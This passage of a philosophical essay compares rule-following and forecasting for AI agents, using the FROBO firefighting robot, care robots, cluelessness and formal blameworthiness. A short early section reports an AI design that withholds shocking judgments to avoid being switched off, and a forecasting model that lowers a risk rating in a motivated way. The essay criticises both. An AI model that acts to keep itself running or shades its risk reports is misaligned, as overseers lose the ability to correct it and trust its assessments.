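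Yudkowsky regards such prohibitions as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking rather than to single acts. A mind with the opposite bias, which overestimated how much its actions harmed others, would need the opposite rule. He exempts a society of AIs whose estimates are well calibrated, meaning neither too high nor too low on average at any level. In his view, the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in a well-designed AI. He would not take it as a warning sign if such an AI judged that it should push one person in front of a train to save five, after counting the effects on people who heard about the act.

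Comstock and Lucas also claim that machines lack the human tendency to favour themselves and their loved ones, but their design makes this doubtful. They write that HedonMed must give answers its users can accept "for its own survival", and that it has a decisive reason to withhold a judgment so shocking that everyone would agree to switch it off. HedonMed might defend this by pointing to the patients it could help if it stayed on, but Yudkowsky thinks humans should distrust conclusions like "it is best for everyone if I remain in charge".

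A machine could also acquire a bias without evolving it. People with the flaws Yudkowsky describes build AI systems and write the text that language models learn from. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' forecasting model lowered its risk rating when the agent again proposed pouring water beside a live power strip. This is only one episode, but it looks a lot like motivated reasoning.

An agent with no self-interest can still be too optimistic about the actions it chooses. Suppose it compares ten actions that are all worth 0, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The action that looks best will seem to be worth about 15 on average, because the agent picks the action it overestimates most. With 100 actions, the figure is about 25. Drastic actions are often the hardest to forecast, so they are especially likely to look best by mistake. A rule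 against them can therefore help even an agent whose errors are unbiased.

A well-calibrated agent would correct for this by lowering its more extreme estimates. Yudkowsky's exemption therefore still holds, but only for agents that know how large their errors tend to be. The language-model agents in the earlier experiments have not shown that they know this.

### FROBO and the insulin

Bauer's agent uses either a rule or a calculation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) instead lets an agent apply several ethical theories at once and give less weight to a theory in cases where its verdict is unreliable.

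Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It has time to save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that could keep dozens of diabetics alive if the blockade lasts, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. FROBO has a rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the right room. Its utilitarian calculation favours the left, because FROBO predicts that the blockade will continue. With more computing power, it would have concluded that the blockade would probably end fairly soon.

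A *moral credence* is the weight c(t) that an agent gives to an ethical theory *t*. The weights add up to 1, and Szabo and Modgil treat them as the shares of people who support each theory. Each theory also gives every action *a* a score t(a). The agent chooses the action with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the average of its scores weighted by the credences:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

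A *contextual feature* is a number g(a, t), above 0 and at most 1, that measures how far the agent can rely on theory *t*'s verdict on action *a* in the current situation. In this example, the feature reflects the limit on FROBO's computing resources. One way to apply it is to multiply each credence by the feature, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Because the resulting weights can differ between actions, the agent has a *credence profile*, a separate set of credences for each action.

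FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Szabo and Modgil set the feature for the utilitarian verdict on the left room to 0.1 and leave the other three features at 1. For the left room, the weights become 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to sum to 1. The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

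Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. With these numbers, FROBO would save the patient even without the discount, by 1.2 to 0.6. The discount changes the choice if deontology gives the right room only 1:

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Insulin |
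| After the discount | 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.13 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Patient |

Discounting a theory because its forecast is poor seems sensible, but it is different from correcting the forecast. Suppose that losing the insulin would kill 24 people if the blockade continued and nobody if it ended. Saving the insulin then prevents more expected deaths than saving the patient whenever the chance of a continued blockade is above 1/24, or about 4%. Even if a longer analysis had given FROBO an 80% chance that the blockade would end, saving the insulin would save 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 lives on average. A utilitarian could therefore accept that FROBO's forecast was poor and still object to the discount.

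### When every theory agrees and the agent disagrees

The *weak Pareto principle* requires the combined ranking to place one action above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that their method can violate this principle, even though it seems almost impossible to deny, and illustrate the violation with a second version of FROBO.

This robot replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, under which it follows a rule if one applies and calculates otherwise. A rule about saving lives gives the patient's room a score of 3. No rule covers the insulin, so the robot calculates a score for the insulin's room and gets 4. Act utilitarianism, under which the robot always calculates, again gives the insulin 1 and the patient 0. The insulin therefore scores higher under both theories.

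The robot's computer is now so weak that every calculated verdict has a feature value of 0.1, and only the rule about saving lives still has a value of 1.

| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Weights before the discount | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Expected choiceworthiness before | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Weights after the discount | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
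| Expected choiceworthiness after | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO now saves the patient, even though both theories rank that option lower. This is possible because two-level utilitarianism, which gives the higher scores, now has a weight of 0.87 for the patient's room but still only 0.4 for the insulin.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The best-known case is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted them at a lower rate. To use invented numbers, suppose an easy department admits 90% of women and 80% of men, and a hard one admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If 20 women apply to the easy department and 80 to the hard one, 42 of the 100 women get in. If 80 men apply to the easy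 department and 20 to the hard one, 68 of the 100 men get in. The theories correspond to the departments, and the two rooms correspond to the women and the men.

Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a problem, and there is some reason to agree. Both theories favor the insulin because of the same unreliable forecast about the blockade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

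However, the method doesn't use this reason. Both verdicts on the insulin receive the same discount, which cancels out when the weights are rescaled, so the insulin would score 2.2 even if the forecast about the blockade were perfect. The choice changes only because act utilitarianism has less influence on the score for the *patient's* room.

The result also depends on where a theory sets its zero point. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores makes them 2 and 1. The gap in favor of the insulin is unchanged, but the totals become 2.8 for the insulin and 2.74 for the patient, so FROBO switches to the insulin. This could not happen if both rooms had the same weights. The comparison with Simpson's paradox explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice. When a ward's records mislead Robot S, the adjustment formula corrects them by using the same mix of patients for every action.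 Using the same mix of theories for both rooms would likewise lead FROBO to choose the insulin.

### Rules as stored agreements

Resource-rational contractualism gives rules a different source. On this view, which Levine and colleagues propose for AI systems, a good rule stands in for the agreement that everyone affected would ideally reach. In one formal version, the benefit of an arrangement *x* is the product of what each person gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

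benefit(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

One arrangement might give two people gains of 9 and 1, while another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger sum (10 versus 8), but the second has the larger product (16 versus 9). If anyone gains nothing from an arrangement, its product is zero.

Suppose an agent can follow a stored rule with an expected benefit of 10 or simulate a negotiation with an expected benefit of 12. Subtracting 1 for the effort of using the rule and 4 for the effort of simulation leaves 9 and 8, so the agent follows the rule. If higher stakes made both benefits ten times larger while the effort stayed the same, the results would be 99 for the rule and 116 for simulation, so the agent would do the extra reasoning.

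An agent can also use methods between following rules and relying on its own predictions. For example, it can imagine what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same thing, or copy the solution to a similar case. It can also ask the people concerned, which may be necessary when a situation is new and involves many parties.

An agent that understands a rule as a stored agreement can also make exceptions in a principled way. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 pm. One New Year's Eve, all the neighbours within earshot of a party have been invited and are happy for it to go on late. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban, but an agent that does know can see that the people the rule protects don't want it enforced that night.

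This works best when an exception can benefit everyone. FROBO's dilemma is harder because saving either the patient or the diabetics' insulin leaves the other side no better off than if both rooms had burned, so both products are zero. The parties might have agreed on a policy before the fire, when nobody knew who would be the patient and who would need insulin. But their choice would depend on how long the blockade was likely to last, which FROBO can't predict.

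### Cases that nobody planned for

Rules fail in situations their makers did not foresee. Szabo and Modgil use the standard example of a park that bans vehicles to protect pedestrians, when an ambulance needs to reach an injured person inside. Another example is a robot that takes Asimov's First Law literally and stops a bystander from making an emergency cut in a victim's windpipe to let the victim breathe.

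Bauer's agent calculates consequences when its rules don't determine what to do. That would not help in either example, because a rule clearly applies and gives the wrong answer. Hare saw that critical thinking may be necessary even when no rules conflict, since every new situation differs from earlier ones in some way that may matter. Szabo and Modgil would lower the agent's credence in the rule. Levine and colleagues would have the agent consider the rule's purpose, which makes the ambulance case easy.

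Forecasts are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations. For example, the Transformer in Madapathi's early tests did badly mainly on values outside the range it had seen in training. If novelty makes a rule and a forecast equally untrustworthy, Szabo and Modgil's method discounts both by the same amount, and rescaling restores the original weights. The agent is then as confident in its choice as it would be in a familiar situation. It would often do better to ask a person or take a step it can reverse, though FROBO doesn't have time to do either.

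### Rules that need a forecast

Other rules besides Asimov's First Law also require prediction. Robot S can check whether it has a blood pressure reading, but it can't follow "do not cause harm" without estimating the risk of a fall. If the rule forbids any risk, S can neither lift the patient nor call a nurse, since the patient may fall either way. If the rule allows small risks, S needs a threshold and must still calculate whether each action stays below it.

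FROBO's rule is somewhere in between. To recognise that someone is in immediate danger, the robot has to predict what the fire will do over the next few minutes, which is much easier than predicting a blockade. Szabo and Modgil treat the rule's verdict as fully reliable, but it would be less reliable if smoke hid the patient or the fire was about to go out.

The rules an agent can follow with the least forecasting tend to be the crudest. They also rest on their designer's forecasts, so whether the agent should follow them depends partly on whether the designer's predictions are better than its own.

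### Knowing when to switch

An agent that uses both rules and forecasts needs a way to tell when its forecasts are bad. Szabo and Modgil simply assign 0.1 to FROBO's utilitarian verdict. FROBO could not have worked out that value itself without something like the longer analysis it had no time for.

HedonMed's clock shows whether a calculation will finish in time, but it can't show whether the answer will be right. On the second ward, S finishes in time and is badly wrong. S also estimates a larger benefit from lifting there, 8 points per patient compared with 5 on the first ward. A robot that switched to rules only when its estimated benefit was small would therefore be more likely to switch to rules on the first ward, where it should keep lifting.

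Levine and colleagues told their models to choose a method based on how unusual a case was and how much was at stake, but did not require them to detect errors in their own understanding of the facts. They leave open how an agent would learn to choose, and suggest training it with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for effort. Such training would still require someone to know which answers were accurate.

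Checking forecasts against results is more promising, but the results have to come from cases like those in which the agent will act. Suppose S tests itself on the second ward by predicting what happens when nurses lift patients. It predicts 2 falls in 100 lifts and sees 2, because the nurses lift only patients with normal pressure. S passes the test and then lifts everyone else. If it checked its own lifts instead, it would soon notice the problem, but with a true risk of 0.17, about 3 of the first 20 patients would fall. Someone who knows how the nurses choose their patients could tell S to follow the rule before any patient falls.

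## What an agent ought to do when it cannot foresee everything

Some of an agent's choices will turn out badly, whether it follows a rule or its own forecast. If Robot S lifts a patient with low blood pressure and she falls, consequentialists can disagree about whether S did the wrong thing, even if they agree on what S knew and how bad the fall was. Some judge an act by its actual results, and others by the results the agent had reason to expect.

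### Rightness and the method of deciding

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, works with *objective consequentialism*, under which the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good. He contrasts this with what he calls *subjective consequentialism*, under which anyone facing a choice should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. Railton thinks that someone who accepts the first as a test for acts may have good reason to avoid the second as a way of making decisions.

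Railton gives the example of Juan, a devoted husband. When a friend asks why he doesn't spend his time on needier people, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. Juan doesn't calculate before he does something for his wife, but he would change his life if he thought it morally indefensible. Railton suggests that Juan is a *sophisticated consequentialist*, committed to doing what is best but not to any particular way of deciding. Calculation is also too slow in some emergencies and pointless for choices such as which shoelace to tie first.

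Bales (1971) had already used a similar distinction in *Act-utilitarianism* to answer critics who found the theory impractical. He argued that they confused an account of *right-making characteristics*, the features that make an act right, with a *decision-making procedure*. A theory could be correct about what makes acts right and still be a poor method for choosing what to do.

Railton applies "subjective" to a method of deciding, but philosophers also use the word for a rival test of rightness, on which an act is right if it has the highest expected value. He notes in a footnote that he could have made his main arguments with expected value instead of actual outcomes. An agent that tries hard to calculate may still miss the act with the highest expected value, just as it may miss the act with the best results.

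The rival test has two main versions. *Prospectivists* use the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, and *subjectivists* use whatever the agent actually believes.

### Three drugs

The best-known case for expected value comes from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor has three drugs for a patient's illness. Drug B will certainly cure him but cause some unpleasant side effects. One of the other two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The values below come from Feldman's retelling in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006).

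| Choice | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | +75 for certain | 75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No drug | −50 for certain | −50 |

The doctor should obviously prescribe B, even though she knows that either A or C would do better. If the right act is the one with the best results, she knows that prescribing B is wrong. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, quotes Jackson's diagnosis that nothing can guide what an agent does unless it is somehow "present to the agent's mind". The doctor doesn't know that A would cure the patient, so that fact can't guide her choice.

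Objectivists can use Bales's distinction to reply that a sensible decision procedure recommends prescribing B, even though that is not the right act. Feldman finds this position in a textbook by Mark Timmons, who adds that a doctor who follows the procedure avoids blame even when she acts wrongly.

The objective standard also fits how people take advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that A is the cure phones the doctor and says, "You ought to prescribe A." The doctor would naturally take this to mean that her obligation had been to prescribe A all along. A prospectivist has to say that her obligation was to prescribe B until the call changed it.

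This is an advantage, but objectivism also has a serious drawback. A doctor who cared above all about avoiding wrong acts would always choose A, which has an even chance of being right, over B, which is certain to be wrong, even though choosing A risks the patient's life.

### The two robots under each standard

The care robots have the same problem. For now, we count only what happens on the ward in the next few minutes. We assume that each patient either would or would not fall if the robot lifted her, that she either would or would not fall while waiting for a nurse, and that the two are independent among patients with the same blood pressure. Calling the nurse is best only for a patient who would fall if lifted but not while waiting. Among patients with low pressure, the chance of this is 0.32 × 0.98, or about 31%. So when Robot F detects low pressure and sensibly calls the nurse, it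 does the objectively wrong thing about 69% of the time.

| | Robot S (lifts everyone) | Robot F (uses its sensor) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectively right, normal pressure | 98% | 98% |
| Objectively right, low pressure | 69% | 31% |
| Objectively right, all patients | 95% | 91% |
| Average points per patient | 5 | 7 |

S performs the objectively right act more often, but F does more good. The percentages don't measure how much is at stake. Each of S's mistakes leaves a patient 90 points worse off, while most of F's additional mistakes leave a patient 10 points worse off by making them wait when they could have got up safely.

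An objectivist could grade wrong acts by how much they lose, or judge acts by real chances instead of actual results. Hajek lists this second option in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* as one of three possible ways to rescue objective consequentialism. If low pressure gives a patient a real 0.32 chance of falling, and nothing further settles whether she will, then the right act is always to call the nurse, which F always does and S never does.

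For a patient with low blood pressure, the standards give these answers:

| What makes an act right | S ought to | F ought to |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual results | Lift or call, whichever would turn out better | The same |
| The real chances of its results | Call | Call |
| The chances given the robot's evidence | Lift | Call |

Subjectivists agree with the last row as long as each robot believes what its evidence supports. The two versions can give different answers on the second ward, where the records misled S about the risk of lifting. If S also had information that the nurses choose whom to lift by measuring blood pressure, its evidence would no longer support an estimate of 0.02. If S still believed that estimate, a prospectivist could say that it ought to call the nurse, while a subjectivist would say that it ought to lift.

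### Beating Karpov

Jackson's case suggests that objective consequentialism is a poor guide. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that it is false because it requires the impossible. Suppose your career depended on her beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She can make each of the moves in many sequences, and at least one of those sequences would win. But she can't beat Karpov, and nobody would say she had a duty to. In ordinary life, finding the act with the best consequences is usually even harder than finding the winning moves.

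Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets out her argument in steps, which shorten to these:

1. According to objective consequentialism, you ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.
2. In some situations, you can't produce the best consequences.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
4. So objective consequentialism is false.

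The argument depends on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder holds that you can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely, or at least much more likely, that you will. In this sense, the tennis champion Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most players, though he sometimes misses. A beginner who beat the chess champion Karpov by luck would not have had the ability to beat him.

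Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) with the example of a safe locked with a ten-digit combination you don't know. You can dial any ten-digit number, including the correct one, which would open the safe. Carlson's first objection is that there is therefore a perfectly good sense in which you can open the safe, so the second premise is doubtful.

Howard-Snyder answered that this sense has nothing to do with obligation. Andrić agrees, and borrows Eric Wiland's example of an article explaining how to cure AIDS. You can type every letter of it in the right order. If that made you able to write the article, you would surely have a duty to write it, but you have no such duty.

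Carlson's second objection is better. Objective consequentialists can say that your duty is to dial 448-961-5237, which you can do even if you can't do anything under the description "produce the best consequences". Dialing is obligatory because it has the best consequences. Howard-Snyder complained that this turns the theory into a huge list of unrelated duties, such as a particular pawn move for one person and checking email for another. Andrić replies that the duties are related, because the same fact explains why each one is on the list. A formula can explain why acts are obligatory without being an instruction that anyone can follow.

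Carlson's reply applies to Robot S. S can call a nurse by sending one signal, so an objectivist who tells S to call the nurse for this patient isn't asking for the impossible. But S can't call the nurse for exactly those patients who need it.

The reply saves objective consequentialism from contradiction, but the person at the safe still has a duty she cannot identify. Andrić admits this, and thinks that not knowing *which* act to perform ultimately defeats the theory. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, Qizilbash (1999) thinks Howard-Snyder underestimates the defence that limits the theory to acts people can perform, but that other arguments connected with "ought implies can" still discredit the theory.

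### Consequences without end

So far the robots' results have covered only a few minutes, but consequentialists have no obvious reason to stop counting there. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. In 2000, James Lenman argued that people are in the doctor's position all the time. Because they have no idea what the long-term results of their acts will be, he said, they have no idea what consequentialist reasons they have, and a theory that can't guide anyone is inadequate.

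In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains how even small acts have large effects. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her and yourself, and then other people by a few seconds each. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and affects others in turn.

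The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon die away. Greaves thinks this is plainly wrong, since the number of altered lives grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects cancel out. The sum of *n* independent steps, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, typically gets further from zero as *n* grows, in proportion to √n. Its average distance from zero is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The distant effects of helping the old lady are therefore almost certainly larger than the benefit to her. Nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad overall, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her is objectively better than walking on.

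This makes actual results an even worse standard for comparing the robots. Over the whole future, S and F each have about an even chance of doing the objectively right thing, and a blood pressure sensor barely changes those odds.

Expected value works much better. For any story in which lifting a patient leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her in bed does so. If the dictator counts as −1,000,000 and the two stories are equally likely, they lower the expected value of both actions by the same amount, so F keeps its average advantage of 2 points.

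Feldman thinks expected value is even harder to use than actual value. Jackson's doctor would have to list every alternative and every possible outcome of each, then assign each outcome a value and a probability. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on the US market, and different doses and combinations would add more alternatives. He takes an outcome to be a whole future history of the world. In one such history, a patient given aspirin feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler.

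Greaves replies that the doctor only has to compare drugs, which she can do without knowing the total for any of them, because whatever is equally likely under both drops out of the comparison. This deals with the future child, but not with the 24,000 drugs. A doctor or a robot still has to decide which alternatives are worth comparing, and the formula for expected value doesn't help with that decision.

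### When the unknowns do not cancel

Greaves's defence assumes that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to expect one than another, a rule called the *principle of indifference*. Lenman rejects it, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when they are ten named colours, including red.

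Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true, because people rely on one when they toss an unfamiliar coin or work out what a medical trial implies. Nobody has yet stated the right restriction. She still thinks the old lady's case clearly falls within it, because every story about the effects of helping her has an exact counterpart about the effects of walking on. That seems right, though it rests on intuition.

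In other cases, the unknown effects have no such counterparts. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases where there are some reasons to think that one act would have much better long-term effects, different reasons to think that another would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for mosquito nets. Charity evaluators count the young children whom the nets save from malaria. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no justification for treating the chances as equal.

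A hospital could face a small version of this problem. Regular lifting by a robot might help patients regain their strength, or it might make them dependent. Suppose one reasonable set of probabilities puts the long-term effect of a lift at +4 points and another puts it at −12. For Robot S, lifting is then worth 9 points under the first set and −7 under the second, while calling a nurse is worth −2 under both.

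Greaves considers agents that keep both sets of probabilities instead of choosing one. She compares three rules for such an agent:

- An act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on *every* set. S may lift or call.
- An act is permissible only if no other act has a higher expected value on *any* set. S may do neither.
- If the sets disagree about which act is best, it is indeterminate which acts are permissible.

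Greaves finds the third rule the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the first two, the options all have the same status, so the agent might as well pick one at random. But she isn't sure the discomfort is justified, because choosing a degree or a job has the same structure and most people manage it without feeling paralysed.

Using expected value therefore resolves the original worry, but it resolves complex cluelessness only if the agent settles on a single set of probabilities. A robot's designers will usually choose one without noticing, because the program requires specific numbers. The robot will then act without hesitation, even though other designers could just as reasonably have chosen different numbers and built a robot that did the opposite.

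Some philosophers think that none of this counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. An online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can track it. These are good defences of consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right, but they are little help to someone who has to program a robot.

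### Obligations that depend on the agent

Prospectivists already accept that S and F can have different obligations towards the same patient, because the robots have different evidence. But two agents with the same evidence can still make different predictions if one has more computing power.

If a chess position contains a forced win, the rules and the position of the pieces already imply it, so a beginner has all the evidence she needs. A perfect reasoner calculating expected value from that evidence would favour the winning move, so she would still be obliged to beat Karpov. Similarly, the platform that moderated a polarised social network had complete information about the network, but the planner that could look only two steps ahead chose the wrong users to sanction. Judged by its evidence alone, that planner made a mistake. We can say that it did as it ought only if we also consider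 its limited computation.

In *The responsibility of bounded agents*, Richard Lewis proposes a moral code that is "parameterized for agents' computational architecture types", so that what it requires depends on the kind of mind or machine that has to follow it. He would build the code with ideas from reinforcement learning and from bounded optimality, which takes as its standard the best program that a given machine can run. He hopes the code would also clarify the responsibility of people with impaired self-control. Only a short abstract appears to be publicly available, and it doesn't include the moral code.

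One simple version would require an agent to run the program with the highest expected value among those its machine can run. The agent's avoidable regret would measure how far it falls short. The beginner at the chessboard could satisfy this requirement and lose, while a modern chess program, which can beat any human champion, could not.

The simple version of such a code holds all agents to the same standard, though critics may object that it doesn't. It is like the rule that drivers should be able to stop within the distance they can see. The rule requires a lower speed in fog than in sunshine, and a driver with poor brakes has to go more slowly than one with good brakes, but they are all following the same rule.

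One can test for a double standard by giving both agents the same information and abilities. If S had F's blood pressure reading, S would also be obliged to call the nurse when the pressure was low, so the evidence standard treats the robots alike. Suppose instead that a hospital allowed S to lift at any risk below 0.12 but F only at a risk below 0.05, because it expected more of the better robot. Both robots then meet a patient and know that her risk is 0.08. Lifting her is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and calling a nurse is worth −2. S would lift her and F would not, so she loses 4 points if she is assigned F, the better predictor. It is hard to see how the hospital could justify to her a standard that varies between agents in this way.

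Another objection to the simple version is that a hospital could reduce its robots' obligations by buying worse sensors. The hospital's own obligations would stay the same, because buying a robot is also a choice with predictable consequences. If F does 2 points better per patient than S, a hospital that chooses S gives up 20,000 points over 10,000 patients, and it needs a good reason to do so.

### Checking before acting

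An agent can often improve its foresight before it acts. Suppose S has a blood pressure cuff and knows what the readings mean. It now has a third option, to take a reading before deciding whether to lift or call. Like Robot F, it would lift patients with normal pressure (worth 8 points) and call a nurse for the others (worth −2), so it would average 7 points per patient instead of 5.

The cuff is therefore worth 2 points per patient, before subtracting points for the time or discomfort of using it. If that deduction is less than 2 points, S ought to use the cuff, and if it is more, S ought to lift without checking. The benefit comes entirely from the one patient in ten for whom the reading changes what S does. Calling the nurse for her is worth 20 points more than lifting her, which averages to 2 points per patient. Similarly, a test that identified the cure in Jackson's case would be worth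 100 − 75 = 25 points to the doctor.

An unreliable cuff is worth less, and it becomes worthless well before it is as bad as a coin toss:

| Share of readings that are wrong | S's best response to a "low" reading | Value of the cuff per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Call a nurse | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | Call a nurse | 0.9 |
| 1 in 5 | Lift anyway | 0 |

If one reading in five is wrong, most patients with a "low" reading have normal pressure, because normal pressure is much more common. The risk of lifting such a patient is about 0.11, just below the 0.12 at which S should call. S would therefore lift everyone whatever the cuff showed, so it has no reason to use the cuff.

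Checking creates a problem for objectivists. Suppose that using an accurate cuff loses S half a point. If the patient's pressure is normal, S would get 8 points by lifting her straight away and 7.5 by checking first. If her pressure is low, S would get −2 by calling straight away and −2.5 by checking first. So checking is never the best act, and S knows this before it starts. The same is true of drug B. An objectivist can still recommend checking as part of a good decision procedure, but has to add that a robot that checks never does the right thing at that moment. Under the expected value standard, S ought to check.

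Subjectivists have a different problem, because an agent that is badly wrong may see no reason to check. On the second ward, half the patients have low pressure. S lifts everyone, and the true average is −7. Using the cuff would raise the average to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3, an improvement of 10 points per patient. But S believes from the records that lifting is almost always safe, so it estimates that a reading would hardly ever change what it does. If S ought to do whatever seems best by its own beliefs, it has no duty to check on the ward where checking would help most. This does not settle whether anyone is to blame for S's ignorance.

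Deciding whether to check also takes effort, and so does deciding whether that effort is worthwhile. Railton discusses the same regress for deliberation. His solution is to develop settled habits of giving more time to some kinds of decision than others, depending on how important and predictable they seem and how much information is available. S could similarly make a habit of taking a reading before every lift, unless the patient is already slipping off the bed.

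## Blame in proportion to what an agent could foresee

An agent can act wrongly without deserving blame. Jackson's doctor, who prescribes the safe drug because she can't tell the cure from the poison, does the objectively wrong thing, but nobody would blame her. An agent can also deserve blame for doing the best thing available, as the doctor would if she chose a drug because she believed it was the poison and it turned out to be the cure. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, mention a third possibility, that a person in a moral dilemma may act wrongly whatever she does and still not deserve blame.

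When Robot S lifts a patient with low blood pressure and she falls, we can therefore ask how much S is to blame without deciding whether it acted wrongly. That seems to depend on how likely a fall was, as far as S could tell, and on what else S could have done. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and several co-authors have turned this idea into formulas.

### From responsibility to blameworthiness

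*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses elections to introduce *degree of responsibility*. A supporter's degree of responsibility for a candidate's victory is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make hers decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. If he wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides first, so N is 5 and her degree of responsibility is 1/6.

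This calculation uses all the facts, including ones the agent didn't have. The *degree of blame* is instead the agent's expected responsibility, averaged over the possibilities it saw before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

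Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions it could have taken. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in both. They start from an agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of a utility function and the probabilities the agent gives to different structural causal models and starting conditions. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome, they first calculate how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

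δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′)))

If the alternative was at least as likely to lead to the outcome, δ is zero.

This number alone would be too harsh. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but people don't usually blame someone in Bob's position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the score when the alternative would have cost more:

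degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The cost c of an action can include effort, time, emotional strain and danger. N is any number larger than the cost of every available action. The agent's overall *degree of blameworthiness* for the outcome is the highest score of any alternative, and is between 0 and 1.

A larger N gives less weight to cost. If giving up his life costs Bob 99 and doing nothing costs 0, his score is 0.01 when N is 100 and 0.90 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the right weight is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation.

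Each score concerns a single outcome. In one example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent that doesn't pull the lever has a score of 0 for the five deaths, which it couldn't have prevented, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

### Scoring the care robots

For the care robots, the outcome is a fall and the alternative to lifting is calling a nurse. If the two actions are equally burdensome, blame depends only on the difference in their risk of a fall.

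| Robot and patient | Risk of a fall if it lifts | Risk if it calls | Blameworthiness for a fall after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, any patient | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| F, normal pressure | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| F, low pressure | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

F would be ten times as blameworthy as S for lifting the same patient with low pressure. F calls the nurse instead, and if the patient falls while waiting, F's score is 0 because lifting her would have been riskier. Making the patient wait could also count as a cost of calling. If that cost is 10 and N is 20, every score in the table halves, so F's score for the patient with low pressure is still ten times S's.

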